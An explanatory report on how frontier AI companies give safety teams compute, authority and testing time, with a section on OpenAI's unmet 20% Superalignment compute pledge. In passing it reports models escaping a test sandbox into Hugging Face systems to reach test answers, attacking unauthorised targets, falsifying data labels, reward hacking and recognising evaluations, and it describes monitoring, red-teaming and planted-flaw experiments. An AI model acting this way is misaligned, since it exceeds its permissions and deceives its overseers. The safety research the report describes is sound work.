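# Compute, authority and time pressure for safety teams inside AI companies

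## What safety teams do and what they need from their company

Safety teams at the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work out how those models could cause harm and try to prevent it. The term here covers any group inside such a company that researches how to make models behave as intended, tests them for danger, builds safeguards or writes safety policy. The company that wants to sell the model also controls what the team has to work with. The team needs compute, which is the processing power of the specialised chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models. It also needs authority, which here means some say over whether and when a model launches, and time between receiving a model and the launch date.

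### Four kinds of safety work

Alignment research tries to get an AI system to act as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Researchers change how a model learns, put it in situations where it could gain by misbehaving, and observe what it does. A week of this may produce a batch of experimental results, or just one new test. For example, OpenAI built a new test after its models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site held the answers to the hacking test they were taking. The researchers gave a model very hard hacking exercises and placed an easier target on neighbouring systems that it had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on that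 target 55.4% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that Astra's zero on this test is limited evidence of how it would behave in other situations.

Dangerous-capability evaluators write structured tests, called evaluations, to find out the worst a model could do in fields such as hacking and biology, whoever is using it. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described how Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in 2024, could start a thousand copies of a model with one click, each with orders to hack into a simulated computer or website. The team ran thousands of tests that October. Evaluators score the model and judge whether the score crosses a threshold. OpenAI gives its models 322 questions on fixing failed virology experiments. Astra scored 55.78%, above the threshold of 31%, which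 is roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores.

The people who work on safeguards and monitoring build defences meant to keep a capable model from causing harm. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they build classifiers (small programs that scan conversations for forbidden content) and monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions as it works. They also attack their own defences, which is called red-teaming, so a typical week yields a list of new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and fixes for some of them. Much of the job is deciding how much harmless use to block in order to stop harmful use. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that it had chosen a wide margin for its hacking classifiers and that they would continue to block some harmless work.

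Policy staff write the safety rules and reports, and argue with evaluators about what an evaluation result allows the company to claim. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a company must have. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and resigned in 2026, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

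The four kinds of work inform one another. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests. Each round takes computing power and time.

### One model's path to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, makes a convenient example because the company published a fairly detailed account of the steps. (It has since released a successor, whose system card the blogger thezvi reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.)

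A model first learns from a large body of text, then from reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for doing tasks well. This training uses large numbers of the same chips that safety researchers want for their experiments. Somebody also needs the authority to stop a training run. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while engineers tightened the isolation and monitoring of its systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

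Engineers save versions of the model during training, which OpenAI calls checkpoints and Anthropic calls snapshots. Testers who start on a checkpoint gain days or weeks, but the released model may differ from the one they tested. Anthropic ran the evaluations in its card on the final snapshots unless it noted otherwise. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to answer questions about them.

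Next, the company's own staff start using the model. This stage carries risks that are easy to overlook because nothing has launched. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were internal versions that no customer could use. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the episode to a new airplane that falls out of the sky on a test flight and lands on people who were not aboard. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). For Astra, it added alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access.

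Safety teams also evaluate models. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted that companies now test throughout development instead of relying on a final check, and that they do most of the testing in-house. Astra's hacking evaluations show why the work is slow. The model scored 100% on a public set of known flaws in a browser engine. Evaluators suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training, because in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from memory and used that to get in. So they built a new set of 20 flaws that had become public only after the model's training data ended.

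Then experts had Astra attack a real browser, with up to 64 subordinate copies of itself. It had a working attack after 29 hours, five hours after a one-day evaluation would have ended. The experts later found that their build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

Testing safeguards also takes compute, and OpenAI gave a rare figure for how much. One measured portion of its automated red-teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours in Nvidia A100 equivalents, the same as a thousand A100s running for a little over eight days. The figure covers only the model under attack and leaves out the models attacking it. After launch, OpenAI also checks Astra's tool-using work for signs of misalignment in most of its products, which it said takes a significant amount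 of compute.

Staff meanwhile write the system card. OpenAI published Astra's on launch day and kept revising it. On 9 September the company reworked parts of the alignment section to explain the limits of its tests, and on 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured evaluation had distorted. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test of running online influence campaigns, in which a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets, and it released the model without resolving the question.

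The last step is sign-off, the formal approval that a launch requires. For Astra, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, read an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. At Anthropic, outside testers' findings contribute to the launch decision. Approval is not automatic. OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

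### Why compute, authority and time are separate

A company can give its safety team plenty of compute, authority or time while giving it little of the other two. A team with ample compute but no say over launches can produce excellent evidence that a model is dangerous, and the company can release it anyway. An official who can veto a launch needs test results to justify doing so, so the veto is of little use if the team gets the model only three days before launch.

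How much compute a team has determines how rare a problem it can find. Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests models for deception, put Astra through a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is how often it occurs and n is the number of runs. For Astra's 0.17% that gives about 16% with 100 runs and 82% with 1,000. With 10,000 the testers are all but certain to see it. A team that could afford only 100 runs would most likely have reported no falsification at all. (For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 runs were plenty, since it falsified labels in 36 of them.)

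More chips can partly make up for a short testing window. A thousand tests can run side by side, but Astra's 29-hour attack on the browser could not have run in one hour on 29 times the hardware, because each step depended on the last. People also need time to read the results, notice that a test is broken and build a better one. Apollo had three days with Astra, two of them with fast access and a view of the model's reasoning. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, because the window was short and the model so often remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra under time limits and did not complete its tests of whether monitors could keep track of the model during long tasks.

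A shortage of compute also leaves less time, because each batch of tests waits longer for chips. A shortage of authority may be the worst of the three, because a team without it cannot keep its chips when a product group wants them, or its testing period when a competitor announces a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Mint in 2024 that without hard constraints, a company can easily convince itself to cut tests a little short to stay in the race. Apollo conducts such tests for a living, so Hobbhahn has an interest in the matter, but the incentive he described is real. Authority can also be used to add time to the schedule, as when OpenAI stopped training for two weeks.

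Even a team with enough compute, authority and time may not learn what it wants to know. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR how hard it is to learn much from test results about anything beyond the test setting. More compute and time improve a test, but they don't guarantee that the model will behave the same way outside it.

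### What kinds of evidence exist

Almost everything the public knows about these inputs comes from company documents, named former staff, anonymous sources in the press, or sworn testimony.

Company documents are precise, dated and on the record, so outsiders can hold a company to them. They are most trustworthy where they are unflattering, as when OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, or when Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But the company chooses what to include. OpenAI reported its 200,000 GPU-hours without a total, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were a large or negligible share of its compute. *Path to Astra* gives the date of the training pause but not who ordered it, so readers cannot tell whether safety staff had the power to impose it.

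Named former staff can describe how decisions felt from inside, and they put their reputations behind what they say. Robinson's view that OpenAI falls short of the care its work requires carries weight because he worked on a dozen launches. (OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.) But people who leave are more likely to be unhappy than people who stay, and each saw only part of the company. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that about 30 people had worked on the safety of human-level AI and only about 16 remained. Kokotajlo had quit four months earlier and could not say why each of the others had left.

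Anonymous sources can report what current employees are afraid to say openly. The Financial Times relied on such sources for the claim that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised that report and OpenAI's response that automation had made testing more efficient. Readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of who the sources are and why they are talking. Insiders' own knowledge may also be limited. A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that safety procedures were so "siloed" that the employee could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

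Sworn testimony discourages lying because a false statement under oath can be a crime, and in court the other side's lawyers can confront witnesses with emails and meeting minutes. It is probably the best evidence available on questions such as who knew what before a launch. But witnesses forget things, sometimes when it suits them, and their testimony covers only what lawyers or legislators choose to ask. A lawsuit about a company's ownership, for example, may cover its safety work only briefly.

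Most of the record, across all types of source, concerns OpenAI. The company publicly promised 20% of its compute, a figure outsiders could later check. It then lost a string of senior safety staff in 2024, several of whom explained in public why they left. This does not establish that other companies treat their safety teams better, because outsiders have less evidence about a company that promises no figure or whose staff stay quiet. Much of what is known about Anthropic's internal process comes from Anthropic. Some of the people best placed to compare the two companies also have a stake in the answer. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work there, left to join it.

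Even the number of safety staff at the leading AI companies is not publicly known. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources after the companies declined to give figures. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none gave its own number. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 for its own staff materially understated it. xAI did not reply.

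## What safety research uses compute for and how companies divide it

Staff numbers are a poor guide to how many chips a safety team needs. One researcher who trains twenty versions of a large model can use more compute than a department of policy writers. The amount of compute depends mostly on the size of the model and how much text it processes. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Running a trained model, called inference, takes about two.

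### Which safety work needs many chips

Some alignment researchers train models with deliberate flaws, such as a hidden goal or a habit of cheating when nobody seems to be checking. They then test whether their detection methods find the flaw, or whether more training removes it. They know the right answer because they planted the flaw. The compute they need depends on when they plant it. Giving a finished 100-billion-parameter model another 100 million tokens of training takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, or some 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at a realistic speed. Training the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take 100,000 times as much, about 4 million GPU-hours. But a flaw planted late may not behave like one that arose during the original training, and a safety team can't study that question at full size without a large share of the company's chips.

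In another kind of experiment, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. People may someday have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and a small model can stand in for the people. Researchers train the small model on correct answers, have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also train the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done. The score is the share of the gap that the large model closes:

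(large model on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model on correct answers − small model)

If those accuracies are 75%, 60% and 80%, the large model has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap between 60% and 80%, for a score of 0.75. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) mentions a December 2023 paper of this kind from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Each training run can be fairly small, but a study can need many of them. Six model sizes make 15 pairs, and training each pair three times on each of 20 tasks takes 900 runs, not counting comparison runs. The most informative pairs include the company's largest model, and running it takes chips that everyone else wants too.

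Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing. They record its internal activity as it processes text, then often train a second network to break those recordings into recognisable features. One layer of a large model might produce 10,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, recording that layer for a billion tokens takes 20 terabytes, and the model has dozens of layers. Researchers can do much of this work on small models, but a finding about a small model may not hold for the one the company sells.

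Evaluations of AI agents, which work through long tasks with tools, are expensive because each run is long and testers need many runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of the price from the company's own staff's use of agents. It reports that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million over 250 working days. These figures cover the whole research organisation, and customer prices probably overstate OpenAI's own costs.

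Unlike an experiment, monitoring uses compute for as long as a company runs its agents, and it uses more with each agent added. In the system that OpenAI set up after the Hugging Face incident, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with wide variation between workloads.

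Other safety work needs very little compute. People can write a safety framework, interview virologists about what a novice would find hard, or spend a week reading transcripts on a laptop. Designing an evaluation is mostly thinking, but running it takes compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that when Anthropic published figures on its safety compute, it added that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power.

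Few prices are available for individual safety experiments, and the better figures come from safety operations. The 200,000 A100-hours OpenAI reported using for part of its automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra would cost $300,000 at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face break-in probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. These sums would be large for a university but are small for a frontier AI company. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $100 million a day, so $15 million would cover less than four hours of it.

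### How a company divides its chips

A company can't quickly enlarge its supply of chips, so it has to ration them. Anthropic, which has filed for a stock-market listing (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), calls its chips "a single, fungible pool" in a company filing (quoted in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It uses that pool to serve customers, build and study models, and run internal tools. Anthropic adds that demand has historically exceeded capacity. An extra GPU-hour for safety therefore has to come from a customer or another researcher.

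Senior executives make the largest cuts to compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to prune, and that it cancelled its video generator, Sora, even though it thought the technology was amazing. A safety team arguing for compute in the same discussions has no revenue to point to.

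Each team then gets a budget. OpenAI reassessed these budgets every quarter in 2024, according to Kahn's anonymous sources. A team that thought of a new project between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, meaning GPUs beyond its allocation. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the Superalignment team, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. (Neither responded to Fortune.) Both were also responsible for training models and shipping products, so they were weighing the safety team's requests against that work. The sources also thought that a team needed a leader with enough political capital to argue for its share. Any company that is short of chips needs some version of this process, though the account is more than two years old and OpenAI may have changed its own since.

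How much a team can do with the GPU-hours it is approved for depends on which chips it gets. If a company has 50,000 old chips and 50,000 new ones that are four times as fast, and it gives the safety team 10,000 old chips, the team has 10% of the chips but only 4% of the compute. The old chips may also lack the memory or the fast connections to run the newest model at a useful speed, and that is the model the team most needs to study.

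A team's priority also affects how useful its compute is. The software that assigns jobs to chips typically starts high-priority jobs first, and it may interrupt low-priority ones when something more urgent arrives. A low-priority team could receive every GPU-hour in its budget, but only in short stretches at night and between other people's jobs. That is fine for a thousand short tests but close to useless for a training run that needs 1,000 chips together for a week. A fixed number of chips also becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a share of 8% will fall to 2% in a year.

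Priority can also work in safety's favour. When OpenAI tightened security in August 2026, many research workloads had to stop until staff moved them to more secure systems, and the company put safety and alignment work at the front of that queue. In the same episode, other models quickly took up most of the freed chips. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed fell a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI broke the change down by model but didn't separate safety from capability work, so outsiders can't tell how much of the freed compute went to safety. Pausing work on one model gives safety researchers more chips only if someone decides to allocate the chips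 to them.

Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from if the aim is to reduce risk while customers lose as little as possible. Taking chips from customers reduces their service now. Taking chips from capability research delays both better models and the time when that research is finished and its chips become available to customers. In Gan's baseline, customers lose less if the chips come from them, provided they will eventually receive more than 63.5% of all compute; below that share, they lose less if the chips come from capability research. Gan also cites one frontier lab whose 2026 accounts show at least 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, customers of a lab like that lose less if the chips come from capability research, even if they could use all the chips it later frees.

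### Safety's share in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published a measurement of how much of its AI research compute went to safety, but only for one week. The share was about 6%, Aditya Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The week ran from 13 to 20 July 2026, and safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The share was 12% for research that AI carried out, so it must have been below 6% for the rest.

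The 6% is a share of compute for AI research and development, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research took three quarters of a company's compute, 6% of research would be 4.5% of the whole. Six percent of Anthropic's total compute bill for the third quarter would be about $600 million. By Anthropic's own count, the amount for safety research is presumably lower, because some of that bill went to serving customers. This is a lot of money for safety research by historical standards, but 6% is far below the third of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, wanted companies to spend on safety and ethical use.

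A week that the company picked itself may not be typical. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside, which would help show whether a week was typical. Anthropic also expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down together.

OpenAI's disclosures are harder to compare. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute" behind Astra goes into safety and alignment, but gave no percentage. The 20% for monitoring is an overhead on the activity that OpenAI monitors, not safety's share of all compute. Brockman also said that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. That is a large commitment of staff, but protecting the company from hackers only partly overlaps with making its models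 safe.

Outside estimates of total compute exist for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), but they don't show what share goes to safety research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power each company's AI developers use for research and inference, and cautions that this differs from how much the company owns. The distinction matters most at Google and Meta, where the AI lab is one part of a much larger company with other uses for its chips. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI was using only about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

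Staff counts allow only a weak comparison between companies. Glass.ai estimated that about 3% of staff work on safety, but the estimate left out Meta, and three of the four companies it covered said it was too low. Mint noted, however, that Glass.ai had looked broadly, including people with generic job titles, temporary safety fellows and even bug bounty participants.

### Why safety compute is hard to count

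Much safety work also makes models more useful. OpenAI's alignment staff, for instance, try to stop models from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task. A coding model that deletes a failing test is unsafe because it deceives its user, but it is also bad at coding, so the capability team wants the problem fixed too. There is no objectively correct way to classify the GPU-hours spent fixing it as safety or capability work.

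The safety share of compute depends on the counting rule. Anthropic called its 6% figure conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule that counts any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work. Suppose that of every 100 GPU-hours, 3 serve only safety, 5 serve mainly safety but help capability a little, 4 serve both equally, and 88 serve capability. Dean and Larsen's rule would give a safety share of at most 3%. Anthropic's would give 8%, if mainly-safety work counts as safety. A company that counted all work with some safety benefit could report 12%.

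Producing a trustworthy figure takes a lot of bookkeeping. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log the GPU-hours of every workload, along with its owner, the chip type, and the code and data or the model involved. It would convert different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, estimate how much of the compute sat idle, and classify the rest using both AI and human judgement. It would then publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category, and an outside auditor would check the result.

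They describe how a company could cheat, for example by relabelling capability research or running it on somebody else's chips. They think extra measures could keep the error around 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. That would be accurate enough to verify the slowdown they have in mind, which cuts capability research from about two thirds of compute to a fifth, but it looks too coarse to check a safety share of only a few percent.

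### Are resources the bottleneck?

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, called alignment a science problem instead of an engineering one in remarks on The Ezra Klein Show that thezvi reproduced. He thinks the central difficulty is that "we don't know how", not that the labs lack resources or effort. If he is right, giving an alignment team twice as many chips would probably do little to solve the problem.

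Some of the evidence from 2026 supports this. Apollo Research had trouble with Astra partly because the model kept remarking that it was being evaluated. Running a test another 10,000 times would mostly measure how the model behaves when it recognises a test. OpenAI also had plenty of chips in August, as the rapid switch to other models showed. Its largest planned run stayed on hold because the company lacked secure systems and evidence that the model was aligned. Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development.

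When nobody knows how to solve a problem, researchers have to run experiments on many ideas that fail, which can take more compute than applying a known method. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had kept the Superalignment team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. In an essay published by OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described new algorithms as largely discoveries along the path of scaling. If alignment resembles the rest of machine learning, some of its missing ideas will only appear in large experiments. However, alignment researchers often can't tell whether an experiment has worked, which makes compute less useful to them than to capability researchers, who can usually see a score go up.

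AI agents strengthen the case for chips, because they make other research inputs more plentiful. Suppose a safety team has 20 researcher-days and 100,000 GPU-hours a month, and each experiment takes one day of work and 1,000 GPU-hours. The team can run only 20 experiments, because it is limited by labour. If agents raise the available labour to 400 days, the team can run 100 experiments before it runs out of GPU-hours. Something like this may be happening at OpenAI, where agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August and experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot, so the increase can't be due to agents alone. The company expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

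How tight that limit gets depends on whether agents can find experiments that need less compute. If they could answer the same questions with 200 GPU-hours per experiment, the team in the example could run 400 a month and labour would be the limit again. Researchers disagree about how much compute would limit AI-run research in general. According to Tom's Hardware, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks compute might not slow AI-run software progress until its late stages, while Epoch AI argues that progress stalls if labour and compute are complements rather than substitutes. Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI builds its own successors and compute alone limits the pace. The Decoder quoted the company as saying it is "least certain about" whether alignment can be solved in that case. Capability research would speed up, and a safety team with few chips would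 have many agents but too little compute to run their experiments.

Gan models how much safety compute could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety, most heavily in the early months, cuts the chance to 51% and reduces the service customers receive during the period by 11.5%. Gan presents this as a conditional scenario built from risk judgements. The result depends on the assumption, which Robinson doubts, that safety compute steadily produces knowledge that lowers later danger.

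The two sides disagree less than they seem to. More chips clearly help with work that researchers already know how to do, such as measuring rare behaviour, monitoring agents and attacking safeguards, and a team that struggles to get chips will do less of it. Robinson's objection is strongest for the harder problem of making a model choose safely when nobody is watching. But Robinson also wants new science on that problem before companies build significantly more capable systems, and that research will need chips to test ideas, as well as time.

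## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised 20% of its compute to the work. Its leaders thought more chips could help solve alignment. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. People who worked on or with the team say it never received close to 20%. OpenAI says the promise covered safety work across the company.

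### What OpenAI wrote in July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. OpenAI first wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later wrote that it was dedicating that compute "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The second version adds a four-year period and commits the compute to a problem instead of a team. OpenAI also called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

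The goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from later that month, Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027. OpenAI would count the work as a success only if its solution came with evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

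The research plan helps explain the size of the promise. The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale and align more powerful systems. Before they could trust such a system, the researchers needed AI to help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. They also planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and test their methods on deliberately misaligned models. The plan therefore needed a fair amount of compute at the start and far more once the automated researcher existed.

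The pledge also helped OpenAI to hire and keep staff. The announcement advertised jobs and asked machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch fields. Leike posted at the time that 20% of compute was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Years later, Leike told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker that "it was a pretty effective retention tool". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes that remark from their April 2026 investigation of OpenAI, along with their estimate that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. thezvi objects most that people acted on an offer OpenAI itself had proposed. Anyone who took a job there because of the pledge lost something when OpenAI did not deliver the compute, whether or not the research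 would have worked.

### The team's ten months

Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new one, as did researchers from other parts of the company. In November 2023, four months after the launch, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman as its chairman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and Altman soon returned as chief executive.

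Sutskever left the board and, according to Kahn, never came back to work. Some reports said Sutskever was co-leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had no access to its work and did not help direct it after Thanksgiving. The team had lost the leader with the most influence over how the company allocated its chips. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that the crisis grew out of interpersonal tensions that the company had not addressed early enough.

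The team still published its best-known paper the following month, on weak models supervising stronger ones. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to supervise GPT-4, and changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its own confident answers when the two disagreed. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far better than the weaker model. The approach worked much less well on the reward models that help train ChatGPT, so it was promising but not reliable. At the same time, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on the same problem.

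Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. His parting statement was friendly and expressed confidence that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across most tasks) that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned the same week and was much more critical. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his posts of 17 May, in which he said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

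Bloomberg reported on the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. The team's four-year plan had three years and two months left. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other jobs.

### How much compute the team received

Leike complained about compute under his own name but gave no figure. Four days later, Kahn reported in Fortune that a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said it got far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements then put at risk for anybody who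 criticised the company.

Two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew summarised the finding similarly. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. In the passage that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI disputes this claim about hardware but gives no competing figure for the team's share.

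These reports are fairly convincing together, though they may rest on fewer than ten sources, since some of Kahn's could also have spoken to The New Yorker. Former members of a dissolved team have an obvious grievance, and Leike went on to join Anthropic, a competitor. But the two accounts agree, and Leike complained about compute on the record. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the team's compute usage, but it does not appear to have done so.

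The sources for the 1% to 2% figure did not say whether it was a share of chips or of computing power, or what date it applied to. If it was a share of chips, the share of computing power was even lower, because the team had the slowest chips.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that access to compute got worse after the board crisis in November, but one said that the team had been short from the start. If the trouble began after the crisis, it was probably because the team had lost its protector, or because the leadership had little enthusiasm for a group whose co-leader had just tried to remove the chief executive. If it began when the pledge was made in July, OpenAI probably announced the pledge without ever budgeting for it. Both accounts could be partly true, because an early shortage could have worsened after the crisis.

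A conversation reported in The New Yorker suggests that the problem began in July, when OpenAI made the commitment. Leike complained about the compute shortage to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is a second-hand account of a private remark. If it is accurate, one of the executives who decided on the team's requests for chips believed that OpenAI could not have met the 20% target.

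### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way of calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, or 5% a year for four years. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

These readings differ more than they seem to, because the promise covered only compute "secured to date", meaning what OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company's total kept growing. Suppose OpenAI could use an amount C of compute in a year with its July 2023 capacity, and its total triples every year. The company then has C in the first year, 3C in the second, 9C in the third and 27C in the fourth, or 40C altogether. The table shows what each reading would require as a share of OpenAI's total compute in that year.

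| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, however much it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of C every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| A twentieth of C every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Back-loaded: 1% of C for three years, then 17% of C | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

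A newspaper reader in 2023 probably understood the promise as the top row describes it. The announcement's wording is closer to the other three rows, under which OpenAI could keep the promise with between 0.5% and 2% of the compute it had over the four years.

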